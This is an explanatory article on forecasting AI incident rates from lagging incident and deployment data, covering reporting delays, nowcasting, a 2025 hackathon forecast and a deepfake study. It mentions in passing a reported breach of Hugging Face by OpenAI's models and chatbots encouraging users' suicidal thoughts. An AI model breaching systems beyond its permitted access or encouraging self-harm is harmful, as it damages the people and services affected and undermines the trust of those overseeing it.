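# Calibrating AI risk forecasts on lagging incident and deployment statistics

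## Why incident counts trail the risk they measure

An AI risk forecast is an estimate of how often AI systems will cause harm over some future period, and sometimes of how severe that harm will be. Forecasters often fit these estimates to incident counts and to figures on how widely people use AI. An incident is an event in which an AI system harmed someone or something, or nearly did, as defined by whoever is counting. Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as miles driven for a robotaxi company, or the number of users or conversations for a chatbot.

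Incident and deployment statistics both arrive late. Last year's figures describe this year well enough while conditions stay the same, but the delay matters a great deal once someone introduces a safety measure. A safety measure is any change that aims to lower exposure or the harm per unit of exposure, such as a safeguard, recall, suspension, policy or law. For months or years after it is introduced, many incoming records still concern earlier events, so a forecast fitted to them describes a situation that no longer exists.

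Incident counts are therefore a lagging indicator, a statistic that changes only after the risk has changed. A leading indicator is one that people expect to change before the harm does, such as how often a chatbot's safeguard fails in tests.

Most of the public record of AI incidents comes from the news. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public archive that human editors build from contributors' submissions. It reports 9,218 in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, though the Monitor's software sorts news articles automatically and can split one event into several entries. Official reporting has not filled the gaps in this record. The reporting duties in the EU's AI Act and in the Californian and New York laws on frontier AI are narrow, and none of these laws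 requires the authorities to publish the reports.

### From the event to the entry

In May 2023 a patient had a stroke during a sinuplasty, an operation that widens blocked sinus passages. An AI-enabled surgical navigation system called TruDi allegedly contributed to the stroke. Editors added the case to the AI Incident Database as Incident 1528 between May and July 2026, about three years after the operation (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

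Mengesha and colleagues describe the route from a harmful event to a database entry as a funnel with six filters. Someone has to detect the harm, which is harder with a skewed credit score than with a stroke. Someone has to recognise that an AI system may have played a part, which is far from obvious with a surgical complication. A record of the harm has to exist and survive. It then has to reach a person who will report it. A contributor has to notice the report and submit it, and an editor has to judge that it fits the database's definition of an incident. Any of these steps can take months, and a case can drop out permanently at any of them.

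Incidents could reach the database sooner if companies published what they know. The database accepts official responses from developers and deployers, but Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) report in *From Incidents to Insights* that it contains very few. It relies heavily instead on a small group of readers. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named contributors made 4,932. Most contributors simply send in an article they have come across.

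The reporting delay, which is the time between an incident and its appearance in a forecaster's data, varies widely with the kind of harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a mean delay of 170 days for autonomous-vehicle incidents and a median of one day for deepfake incidents after 2021. The two figures are not directly comparable because one is a mean and the other a median. The paper's fitted delay curve for the vehicle incidents implies a median of only about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports raises the mean.

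Both figures cover only the time up to the news report, as does the "reporting lag" in the AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries*, which runs from the incident date to the publication of the first report. Anyone who uses the database has to add the time between publication and entry. Atherton's list gives an idea of the total delay. Of the 148 incidents that editors added from May to July 2026, 56 had happened in those three months, 35 earlier in 2026 and 53 before 2026; four had no date. Editors added the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's models within three weeks of its occurrence on 11 July 2026. They added an allegedly wrongful arrest in Maryland, made after police relied on facial recognition, almost five years after it happened.

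Even the recorded date of an incident can be misleading. In the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to enter the date of the event. If that is unavailable, editors use the date when harm first occurred, then the date of a court filing or first report, and only as a last resort the publication date. An incident filed under its publication date appears to have been reported without delay, and it may be counted in a later month than the one in which it happened.

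### Four factors behind one number

For any month *t*, four factors determine how many reports a forecaster should expect to find in the data today:

*expected reports so far for month t = exposure × harm rate × share of incidents ever reported × share of those reported by now*

Exposure is the amount of use in that month. The harm rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, so multiplying the two gives the number of incidents that happened. The share of incidents ever reported is the fraction that will eventually reach the data. The share of those reported by now starts low and climbs towards 100% as time passes after month *t*. The count is called "expected" because actual counts vary around the product by chance.

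If a system handles 10 million conversations in a month, with 20 incidents per million, there are 200 incidents. If half of them will ever reach the database, and half of those have arrived so far, the database shows 50. Doubling either the number of conversations or the incident rate would raise the count to 100. So would having every incident eventually reported, or having no delay in the reports that do arrive. Only the higher incident rate would mean that the system had become more dangerous to use.

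Mengesha and colleagues worked through a case in which exposure rose while the harm rate fell. They measured exposure as the number of chatbot conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and treated a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. A search of the AI Incident Database found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold rise. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose only about 1.7-fold, from 2.4 million to 4 million. Exposure tripled from 4 million to 12 million, so the harm rate fell from 60% to 33%.

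These estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's published figures to every chatbot on the market, and because three of the twelve entries for 2025 concern safety tests. Mengesha and colleagues ran a simulation that let the harm estimates vary by a factor of two and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. Exposure rose while the harm rate fell in 58.6% of the simulated outcomes, both rose in 9.8%, and the remaining 31.6% could not be classified. A falling harm rate is therefore the most likely reading, but it is uncertain. Whether or not the rate fell, the sixfold rise in entries is a poor guide to it.

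The share of incidents that gets reported depends on how much attention and effort go into finding them. The AI Incident Database's roundup for February to April 2026, written by the editor Atherton, covered 148 entries, up 37% from 108 in the roundup for November 2025 to January 2026. About fifteen of the 148 came from Kosovo, where Atherton had seen reports of manipulated media around an election and then searched the local press, working backwards through older coverage. Those incidents would have happened without the search, so part of the increase reflects closer searching rather than more harm. Atherton described the collection as always a fraction of an unreported or underreported reality.

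That share can also fall, which makes a growing problem look milder than it is. During the 2022 mpox outbreak, English health teams at first asked nearly every patient when symptoms had begun, but the questionnaires became optional as cases multiplied. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (Overton, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) shows that the share of reported cases with a symptom date fell from over 90% before June to around 50% from mid-July, which artificially flattened the curve of cases by symptom date. Swab test dates were available for over 90% of cases for most of the outbreak, but swabs are taken later in the illness. Anyone looking for early signs of AI harm faces the same trade-off between early data and complete data.

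The share of a month's incidents reported so far rises whenever a database's editors work faster. If they clear their backlog in June, May will look worse than any earlier month did the same length of time after it ended.

### A measure that halves the harm

Suppose that 100 incidents happen every month and that all of them eventually reach a database. Editors record 20% in the month of the incident, 30% one month later, 30% two months later and 20% three months later. As long as nothing changes, the database gains 100 entries a month, drawn from four months of incidents. On 1 April, a safety measure halves the harm rate. Exposure stays constant, so 50 incidents happen each month from then on.

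| Month | New entries about incidents before April | New entries about incidents since April | All new entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| April | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| May | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| June | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| July | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The measure worked fully from its first day, but entries fell by only 10% in April. A measure's safety multiplier is the factor by which it changes the harm rate, so 1 means no effect and 0.5 means half the harm. A forecaster who read the multiplier off the monthly entries would put it at 0.9 in April, 0.75 in May and 0.6 in June, although the true value was 0.5 throughout. The drift would last much longer than three months with the delays of the real database, where a third of a recent batch predated the calendar year.

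All of the lag in this example comes from reporting. Often there is also an effect delay, the time between introducing a measure and its effect on the incidents that occur. A law may give companies a year to comply. Car owners may install an update over several weeks. Chatbot users may stay with an older model after the company has released a safer one, as Mengesha and colleagues mention in their own case.

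Monthly entries alone cannot show whether a decline is gradual because reports arrive late or because a safety measure takes hold slowly. Either delay could produce 90 new entries in April, 75 in May, 60 in June and 50 in July, but the forecasts would differ. If the delay is in reporting, incidents had already fallen to 50 a month by June, and entries will drop in July without any further improvement. If the delay is in the measure's effect, 60 incidents happened in June, and any further fall depends on the measure continuing to spread.

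Counting incidents by the month in which they happened, instead of the month in which editors added them, keeps old incidents out of recent months but undercounts those months, because many of their incidents have not been added yet. If the example had no measure and 100 incidents happened every month, the database at the end of June would hold all 100 incidents from March, 80 from April, 50 from May and 20 from June. A chart of these numbers would show a fall of 80% in three months, even though the number of incidents each month stayed the same. A useless measure introduced in April would therefore appear to have worked.

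This gap is called right truncation. Recent incidents are missing from the end of the chart because nobody has reported them yet. The AI Incident Database has the same gap. Atherton's batch contains 28 incidents from May 2026, 13 from June and 15 from July. Eight of the May incidents belong to the Kosovo cluster, which explains part of the drop. Reports that had not yet come in may account for much of the rest, and Atherton notes that editors processed several late-July developments involving AI agents after the cutoff.

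Two people who download the same incident database a year apart will get different numbers for the same month, because later additions and corrections change the data. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) points out that yearly totals for past years also keep changing. A count therefore needs a date that identifies its data vintage, which is the state of the dataset on a given day.

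### The reporting triangle and the nowcast

Epidemiologists and insurers handle truncation by keeping both dates, the date of the event and the date of the report, and laying them out in a table. Here is the example again, with the measure in force from April, as it stands at the end of June:

| Month of incident | Same month | 1 month later | 2 months later | 3 months later | Recorded so far | Share reported by now | Nowcast |
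|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| February | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| March | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| April | 10 | 15 | 15 | – | 40 | 80% | 50 |
| May | 10 | 15 | – | – | 25 | 50% | 50 |
| June | 10 | – | – | – | 10 | 20% | 50 |

In this reporting triangle, each row follows the incidents of one month, and each column holds the reports that arrived after a given delay. The complete rows at the top show the pattern of delays. The dashes at the lower right mark reports that have not yet arrived. Bastos, Economou and colleagues (2018) call that corner the run-off triangle in *A modelling approach for correcting reporting delays in disease surveillance data*. Each diagonal adds up to a monthly total from the earlier table. For example, June's 60 entries cover 20 incidents from March, 15 each from April and May,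 and 10 from June itself.

A nowcast estimates how many incidents have already happened, including those not yet reported. The simplest version divides the number recorded so far by the share of reports that usually arrive by this point. In the complete rows, 80% of a month's reports arrive within two months, so April's 40 recorded incidents point to 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50. May gives 25 ÷ 0.5 = 50, and June gives 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50. These estimates show the full halving in the month it began.

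Comparing months at the same age gives the same answer even sooner. At the end of January, February and March, the database held 20 incidents from the month just ended. At the end of April, it held 10. A forecaster who looked only at the "same month" column would have seen the halving three months before the monthly entries showed it in full. The column would also have shown the effect of the slow-acting measure, since without a reporting delay its entries would have been 90, 75 and 60.

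Real counts vary by chance. If incidents happen independently of one another, a count of 10 has a typical chance error of about 3, and dividing by 0.2 multiplies that error by five. June's nowcast is then 50 give or take 16, compared with 50 give or take 8 for April. The newest month, which people most want to know about, has the least data behind its estimate.

Dividing by the reported share also works only if that share is accurate. Suppose the measure never existed and the editors fell behind in June, recording only 10% of that month's incidents instead of the usual 20%. If 100 incidents occurred, they would have recorded 10. Dividing 10 by 20% would give 50, so the nowcast would show that incidents had halved when they had not. Reporting delays do change in this way, and epidemiologists and insurers have had to develop methods to account for it.

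A nowcast also cannot account for incidents that will never reach the database. It corrects for the last factor in the equation but not for the share of incidents ever reported. If only one incident in ten is ever recorded, a nowcast of 50 corresponds to 500 incidents.

The longer the reporting delays, the further back the correction has to reach. Dengue cases in Rio de Janeiro must be reported within seven days, but Bastos and colleagues found that fewer than half were reported within a week, fewer than 75% within four weeks and no more than 90% within nine. They therefore considered ten weeks a reasonable limit. Abraham and colleagues adjusted the last six months of their series on autonomous vehicle incidents and the last four months of their series on deepfake incidents, which was long enough to cover 95% of the delays in each. Neither window covers an incident that first comes to light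 after three years.

### What will happen and what would have happened

A nowcast covers incidents that have already occurred, and a forecast covers a future period. After a safety measure takes effect, a forecast can estimate either how many incidents will happen with the measure in force or how many would have happened without it. In the example, these numbers for July are 50 and 100.

Suppose that a forecaster in March, unaware of the coming measure, had predicted 100 incidents a month through July. From April onwards, the prediction would have been double the actual count of 50, but exactly right about what would have happened without the measure. Calculating the measure's effect requires that prediction, because the effect is the difference between 100 and 50. Nobody can observe the 100, so it has to come from a model, a comparison with places that had no such measure, or an assumption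 that past patterns would have continued.

A simple before-and-after comparison of incident counts assumes that exposure stays constant, so growth in use can hide a measure's effect. If a measure halves the harm rate in the same month that exposure doubles, a count of 100 incidents before the measure stays at 100 afterward. The comparison shows no effect, although there would have been 200 incidents without the measure.

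Mengesha and colleagues estimate that 4 million of the 12 million chatbot conversations in 2025 were harmful. At the 2024 harm rate of 60%, 7.2 million would have been, so a forecaster who applied the 2024 rate to 2025 use would have overestimated the harm by 80%. The difference of 3.2 million measures the effect of better safeguards only if the rate would have stayed at 60% without them, and incident data cannot show whether it would have, even once they are complete.

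## Forecasts fitted to yearly counts in the AI Incident Database

A forecaster can fit a curve to the number of AI incidents recorded in each past year and extend it into future years. The counts usually come from the AI Incident Database, and Stanford University's annual AI Index report has made them widely known. The method is simple, but it relies on a handful of data points. The most recent count strongly influences the forecast and is also the least complete.

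### How the database and the OECD monitor count

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, recalls starting the AI Incident Database in late 2018 because aviation and nuclear power collected their failures systematically and the AI industry did not. According to the database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant, Sam Yoon, gathered the first batch of incidents by taking search terms from a list of links and reading the promising results on the first three pages of Google. The resulting collection covered "public incidents", meaning those that the press or researchers had written about.

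The editors who now review readers' submissions have to decide how many incidents each story contains. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of tax fraud against many families. An editor could count the scandal as one incident or as one for each family. Disinformation campaigns are hard to count for the same reason, because they contain many separate harms that journalists often report only as a whole. By contrast, several accidents involving the same model of self-driving car can each have their own entry.

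A yearly total in the AI Incident Database combines events of very different sizes and depends on inclusion criteria that change over time. McGregor writes that after eight years the team still constantly refines these criteria.

The OECD automates nearly all of this work in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then pick out the groups that describe an AI incident or an AI hazard, which is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The models also check the individual articles, write a summary and compare it with the ten most similar entries to avoid counting an event twice.

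The software runs every day and covers events from one to four days earlier. It will probably record articles that appear after the four days as a separate event. Because the window is so short, a month's count is nearly complete within days of the month's end, whereas the same month's count in the AI Incident Database may keep growing for years.

The monitor is this fast because it tracks news reports rather than the harms themselves. If an injury from 2023 first makes the news in 2026, the monitor will presumably count it as a 2026 event. The delay between harm and publication still exists, but it no longer appears as a gap at the end of the chart. A forecaster using the monitor to judge a recent safety measure would have few missing reports to worry about, but might mistake old harms for new ones.

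In November 2024, the OECD replaced the older machine-learning methods in its incident monitor with language models, and it has been reclassifying earlier events to match. Until that work is complete, any trend that spans November 2024 partly reflects the change of method.

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, compares the AI Incident Database with the OECD's incident monitor. The monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the database recorded in all of 2025. Both counts have risen steeply, but the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so growing coverage of AI may explain part of the rise.

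### One year, several totals

A year's incident total can grow after the year has ended, as successive editions of the AI Index show. In the 2024 edition, *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2024) reported 123 incidents for 2023. In the next edition, *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2025) reported 233 for 2024, up 56.4% from 2023. That implies 149 for 2023, so the 2023 total had grown by 26 incidents, or 21%, between the two editions.

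Those 26 incidents affect one early claim that safety measures were working. Surfshark (2024), a company that sells privacy software, downloaded the database on 16 January 2024 and split the 123 incidents of 2023 by quarter: 54, 33, 14 and 22. It took the decline as a sign that companies were starting to prevent incidents. In these counts, the second half of the year had 59% fewer incidents than the first. If all 26 later additions belonged to the second half, the fall would shrink to 29%. Late reports could therefore account for up to half of the apparent improvement in the data Surfshark used. The rest could reflect safer products, less press attention or incidents added even later.

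In July 2025, The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025) reported 265 incidents for 2024, 14% more than the AI Index had published that spring. The article does not explain how it counted incidents, so late additions may not explain the whole difference. For 2025, Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* (2026) reported 346 incidents from an analysis by Cybernews, a news site. Stanford HAI's figure of 362 is the newest yearly count.

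| Year of incidents | AI Index 2024 | AI Index 2025 | AI Index 2026 | Other counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 93 (implied) | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 123 | 149 (implied) | – | 123 (Surfshark, January 2024) |
| 2024 | – | 233 | 233 | 265 (The National, July 2025) |
| 2025 | – | – | 362 | 163 (The National, July 2025); 346 (Voice&Data) |

The growth rate also depends on when each year's count was taken. The 2025 edition reported growth of 56% by comparing a new count for 2024 with a 2023 count that included an extra year of late additions. Comparing the first published counts, 123 for 2023 and 233 for 2024, gives 89%.

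Stanford HAI compares 362 incidents for 2025 with the old figure of 233 for 2024, which gives growth of 55%. This is the fairer comparison because both are early counts. Using The National's figure of 265 for 2024 would lower growth to 37%, partly because the 2024 count would have had longer to collect late reports.

Forecasters can also leave out the newest year. The AI Index's 2023 edition stopped its data at 2021 because the AIAAIC database was still processing incidents reported in 2022, according to Baselight's *Number Of AI Incidents And Controversies, 2012–2021 (AI Index, 2023)*. The Decoder's *Incidents of AI misuse are rapidly increasing* (2023) reported that the edition used AIAAIC, which is separate from the AI Incident Database, so its counts do not belong in the same series. Leaving out the newest year keeps forecasters from mistaking incomplete data for a decline, but it delays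 their learning of a real decline by a year.

### The forecast that won the 2025 hackathon

In 2025, a team won the AI Forecasting Hackathon, hosted by Apart Research and BlueDot Impact, with a forecast fitted to the AI Incident Database, beating more than 35 projects. The team predicted that recorded incidents per year could rise 6- to 11-fold within five years.

To get that range, the team divided the ends of its 90% prediction interval for 2030, about 1,250 and 2,500 incidents, by 215, which it described as the figure for 2025. But its own table lists 215 as the total for 2024 and 302 as the median forecast for 2025. Starting from 302, the interval implies a rise of roughly 4- to 8-fold in five years. The median forecast for 2030, 1,902 incidents, is about six times the 2025 median.

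The core of the forecast is a Poisson regression, a standard method for modelling counts. It works with the logarithm of the expected count, so a straight line on that scale means growth by the same percentage every year. The team added a bend at 2021, when the number of recorded incidents began to climb faster. Without the smaller refinements, the equation is:

*log(expected incidents in year t) = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − 2021)*

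The last term is zero up to 2021, so the growth rate depends only on *b* until then and on *b + c* afterward. The team used a slightly more flexible curve than this and gave recent years extra weight.

The regression's data after the bend covered three complete years, 2022 to 2024, and part of 2025. The resulting forecast grows by about 44% a year from 2025 to 2030. Small changes in that rate have large effects on the 2030 figure. At 34% a year, 302 incidents in 2025 would become about 1,300 in 2030 instead of 1,900.

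A second model divided each year's total among seven types of risk, using labels from the MIT AI Risk Repository. It gave extra weight to types whose share had recently surged. It then blended the result with each type's historical share and an equal split among all seven, giving these two more weight in later years.

| Type of risk | 2024 count | 2025 forecast | 2030 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
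| Malicious actors and misuse | 83 | 76 | 691 |
| Misinformation | 40 | 64 | 419 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 40 | 42 | 206 |
| Human–computer interaction | 10 | 30 | 190 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 26 | 37 | 181 |
| Privacy and security | 12 | 30 | 123 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 4 | 20 | 82 |
| All types | 215 | 302 | 1,902 |

The forecasts are medians from a simulation, so the rows do not add up exactly to the totals. Blending with an equal split pulls small types up and large ones down, which probably explains why the smallest types jump in 2025, with socioeconomic harms going from 4 to 20, while malicious use dips after more than doubling the year before.

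### What the back-tests tested

The team checked its method by forecasting past years from earlier data. The model predicted 91 incidents for 2022, 120 for 2023 and 204 for 2024, against recorded totals of 98, 149 and 215. It was too low every time, by 16 incidents on average. A simple baseline, which took the average of the last three years and scaled it by recent growth, missed by 26 on average. The baseline was closer in 2022 and 2023, but its average error was larger because it predicted only 160 incidents for 2024.

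These tests provide little evidence that the prediction interval is the right width. The team reported that the interval covered all three test years, but they had adjusted it until it did. Even an interval that contains the true value only 60% of the time has a better than one-in-five chance of containing it three times in a row. The tests also used forecasts made one year ahead, whereas the headline forecast is for five years ahead.

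The treatment of late reports is a more serious weakness. The team appears to have used a single recent copy of the database for every test, which lists 149 incidents for 2023. Someone forecasting 2024 in January of that year would have seen only 123 incidents listed for 2023. A realistic test would use the data available at the time of each forecast, and the team notes that the database has offered weekly snapshots since March 2021.

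The team estimated the current year's total by scaling up the partial count, using the share of incidents that past years had reached by the same month. For example, if half of a typical year's incidents fall between January and June, the method doubles the new year's count for those months. The result is too low because the new count still lacks late reports, while the counts for past years have had time to include them. The team acknowledged the undercount and proposed measuring the delays from the snapshots instead. It also switched the adjustment off during the back-tests, so they did not test the only part of the method that deals with an incomplete year.

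The forecast does not account for new safety measures. The team added a step that prevents the yearly total from dipping, which would remove at least part of any decline caused by a safety measure. The team warned that its totals could be too high if policy quickly reduced incidents. It expected the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act to increase recorded incidents at first, through better detection and reporting, and to reduce severe failures and misuse only later.

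In a later account of the work, the team said its numbers were forecasts of recorded incidents, not of all AI harm. It pointed out that one person had compiled half of the reports, which could skew the mix of risks. It also noted that the model has no upper limit on incident growth, although growth should slow once nearly everyone who will use AI is already using it. The team thought it would be difficult to estimate the effects of safety policies credibly from the database alone, because the records mix changes in harm with changes in detection. In the meantime, it suggested spelling out scenarios for different policies.

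### How the forecast has fared since

The first real test was 2025. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that the year's count had passed the 2024 total by October. Stanford HAI's AI Index counted 362 incidents for 2025, 20% above the team's median forecast of 302. The team had counted fewer incidents than the AI Index for 2024 (215 against 233), but scaling 362 down by that ratio still gives 334. The model was too low for the fourth year in a row, and late reports will probably widen the gap.

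This miss does not refute the forecast, because the prediction intervals in the back-tests were wide, and one of similar width for 2025 would easily include 362. But it suggests that chance variation between independent incidents is not the main source of error. With an expected count of 302, a Poisson model implies a typical chance error of about 17, while the actual miss was 60. The growth rate, or the effort that goes into finding incidents, must have changed as well. Atherton told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects increased media scrutiny.

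The forecasts for each incident type fit less well. Booth reports that misinformation and discrimination incidents fell in 2025, whereas the team had forecast rises from 40 to 64 and from 26 to 37, respectively. Incidents involving human–computer interaction, such as delusions linked to chatbots, rose as predicted. The forecast of 76 malicious-use incidents looks far too low, since Cybernews counted 132 fraud cases for 2025, which fall under malicious use in the MIT scheme. Cybernews used its own categories, but they would have to be very different from MIT's to explain the gap.

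Some of these labels, which a language model assigns, may also change. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight language models with two expert reviewers on just ten incidents. Several models agreed with the reviewers' joint verdict on the type of risk about as often as the reviewers had agreed with each other. The project now plans to reclassify the whole database with a newer model, so the number of misinformation incidents in 2024 could change even if no one adds or removes an incident.

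It is too early to judge the forecast of 438 incidents for 2026. Atherton's roundup for the end of January ended with Incident 1361, and by 21 September *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* displayed Incident 1697. That suggests about 336 new entries in less than eight months, a rate of more than 500 a year.

However, editors number incidents in the order they add them, and many new entries concern events from earlier years. In the batch from May to July, 91 of the 148 entries concerned events in 2026. At the same ratio, about 200 of the 336 would belong to 2026, with more than three months of the year and all of the late reports still to come. The forecast of 438 would seem too low compared with 500 and too high compared with 200, but neither number measures what the team predicted.

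### A trend after a one-time drop

No safety measure so far has been large enough to visibly change the yearly total. To see how one would affect a fitted trend, suppose that all reports arrive on time, exposure doubles every year, and recorded incidents double with it, from 100 to 200 to 400. At the start of year four, a safety measure permanently halves the harm rate while exposure keeps doubling. Year four then has 400 incidents instead of the 800 the old trend predicted.

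The forecaster can keep the old trend, but it will predict twice the actual count every year from now on. The alternatives are to fit a new trend through all four counts, or to keep the old growth rate and start from the new, lower level.

| Year | Actual | Old trend | Trend refitted to all four years | Old growth rate, lower level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 800 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |
| Six | 1,600 | 3,200 | 1,300 | 1,600 |
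| Seven | 3,200 | 6,400 | 2,111 | 3,200 |

The refitted trend is a straight line through the logarithms of 100, 200, 400 and 400. By coincidence it is exactly right for year five, so the forecaster would have good reason to trust it, but it is 19% too low for year six and 34% too low for year seven. A straight line cannot represent a one-time drop, so the flat year lowers the fitted growth rate to 62% a year instead of 100%. This error is dangerous because it makes the forecast too optimistic. The measure halved the risk per use once, but the forecast is calculated as if it had slowed the growth of harm indefinitely.

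A Poisson regression fitted to the same four years does even worse, because it gives more weight to large counts and therefore to the flat stretch at the end. It predicts about 705, 1,073 and 1,632 incidents, which are 12%, 33% and 49% too low.

Economic forecasters face the same problem when a crisis or policy change moves a series to a new level. The econometricians Michael Clements, David Hendry and Jennifer Castle call this a location shift and regard it as a main cause of systematic forecast failure. An unadjusted model keeps predicting a return to the old level, so it keeps missing in the same direction, as the old trend does in the table.

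One remedy they have studied is intercept correction, which carries the latest forecast error forward. For a trend in percentage growth, the calculation is:

*corrected forecast = old forecast × (latest actual count ÷ forecast for that year)*

In the example, the ratio is 400 ÷ 800 = 0.5, which equals the measure's safety multiplier. Multiplying the old forecasts by 0.5 gives the last column of the table. The name comes from the logarithmic scale, where multiplying by 0.5 lowers the line's intercept without changing its slope.

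Forecasters can apply the correction without knowing why the level changed, which makes it useful when several things happen at once. But they can apply it only after a forecast has missed. At the end of year three, the counts of 100, 200 and 400 gave no reason to expect 400 again in year four. To predict that, forecasters had to know about the measure and estimate its multiplier from other evidence.

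### When the correction fails

The correction treats the whole of the latest error as a permanent change of level. A single yearly count cannot show whether that is true, because several different histories produce 400 incidents in year four:

| What happened in year four | Incidents in year five | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A measure halved the harm rate for good | 800 | 800 |
| A measure stopped exposure from growing | 400 | 800 |
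| A measure halved the harm rate for one year only | 1,600 | 800 |
| No measure worked, and half the reports are still missing | 1,600 | 800 |

If the measure ended the growth in exposure, the slope has changed as well as the level, and the corrected forecast is double what it should be. The refitted trend would also be too high, but it can be more accurate than the corrected forecast when growth slows without stopping. People may also respond to a safety measure by using the system more or in riskier ways, which is one form of what economists call the Lucas critique.

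The error in the last row is the most likely one with the AI Incident Database. The AI Index's first count for 2023 was 123 incidents, 17% below its second count of 149. If a forecaster had predicted 149 and corrected the model against the first count, every later forecast would have fallen by a sixth, and missing entries would have looked like a safety gain by companies. The forecaster therefore has to nowcast the latest year before correcting for it, or compare first counts only with earlier first counts.

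A measure that takes effect partway through a year causes a different error. If the harm rate halves on 1 July of year four and incidents would otherwise have been spread evenly over the year, the year's total is 600. The ratio is 600 ÷ 800 = 0.75, and the corrected forecast for year five is 1,200, although only 800 incidents will happen. Monthly counts, such as those Abraham and colleagues use to forecast deepfake incidents, avoid mixing old and new conditions in this way, but they are smaller and noisier.

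Random variation is a problem even with complete data. When no break has occurred and yearly errors are independent and equally variable, carrying the last error forward doubles the variance of the next forecast's error. Scaling each of the hackathon model's forecasts by the previous year's miss would have changed 120 to 129 for 2023, 204 to 253 for 2024 and 302 to 318 for 2025. The actual totals were 149, 215 and, in the AI Index's series, 362. The correction would have reduced the miss in 2023 and 2025 but increased it in 2024, raising the average miss slightly, from 33 to 34 incidents.

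Forecasters can limit this problem by carrying forward only part of the error, or by averaging the errors of several periods. Both methods make them slower to recognise a real change. They should decide how much of the error to carry forward based on what they know about the measure. A ratio of 0.5 deserves more trust if tests had already shown a safeguard blocking about half of the harmful cases than if nobody can say what might have halved the count.

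## Deepfake incidents and the search for policy effects

Abraham and colleagues looked for effects of safety measures in monthly counts of deepfake incidents. Deepfakes are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI, usually of real people. The counts covered 296 incidents from the AI Incident Database over the 103 months from March 2017 to September 2025. The researchers corrected the counts for late reports and adjusted them for the spread of deepfake tools and for media attention. They then searched for changepoints, which are dates when the level or trend of a series shifts. They also compared the months before and after each of 22 policies.

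They concluded that deepfake risk rose in March 2022 and stayed at the higher level for 43 months. In their view, a TikTok policy had reduced the risk in August 2020, but the large government initiatives of later years had not. Their monthly averages imply that only about 14 of the 296 incidents happened before March 2022, although that period makes up more than half of the series. Any finding about the early years, including the TikTok effect, depends on those few incidents.

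### Correcting for late reports

Abraham and colleagues began by nowcasting the last four months. They multiplied the newest month's count by up to five, assuming that reporting delays had not changed since 2021. The median delay since then was one day, but the mean was 17 days, and 97.7% of reports appeared within four months.

A fivefold correction is too large for a median reporting lag of one day. Multiplying by five makes sense if only a fifth of a month's incidents have been reported. With a one-day median, about half of all incidents reach the news by the following day, so the correction should be no more than about twofold even on the last day of the month. The team's copy of the database dates from 13 October, when even the most recent September incident was almost two weeks old. Five was only a ceiling, and the actual correction may have been much smaller, but if it was close to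 five, it inflated the final month's figure.

A bigger problem is that this delay excludes the wait for a database entry. In 2023, most full reports in the editors' review queue were one to two weeks old, according to *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (2023). Editors also find some incidents long after the press has covered them. Atherton's roundup for November 2025 to January 2026 includes deepfake videos of the Indian politician Manoj Tiwari from February 2020. If the editors attached an article from that month, the method would record a delay of days or weeks, even though the entry took almost six years to appear.

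Forecasters could instead measure the full delay using the submission details that the downloadable data include for every report, as *From Incidents to Insights* describes. A fivefold correction might then be reasonable for the newest month, but forecasters would also have to correct data from much further back than four months.

### Turning counts into a risk signal

Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of eight deepfake tools on GitHub as a proxy for exposure. GitHub is a website where programmers share code and can star projects they like. They added up the tools' stars, halving the weight of each star every 24 months because tools go out of date, and rescaled the total to run from 10 to 100. They used the volume of Google searches for "deepfake" as a proxy for media attention.

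They then estimated how many incidents to expect each month with a negative binomial regression. This works like the Poisson regression in the hackathon forecast, but it allows for more variation. In a Poisson model, the variance of a count equals its expected value, μ. In a negative binomial model, the variance is μ + αμ², so a larger α allows for incidents that come in bursts. The equation for the expected count was:

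*log(expected incidents) = a + b₁ × time + b₂ × time² + b₃ × search interest + log(exposure)*

The exposure term has no coefficient, so the expected count doubles when exposure doubles, and the other terms describe incidents per unit of exposure. An increase of one standard deviation in search interest was associated with 88% more incidents, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect (p = 0.121).

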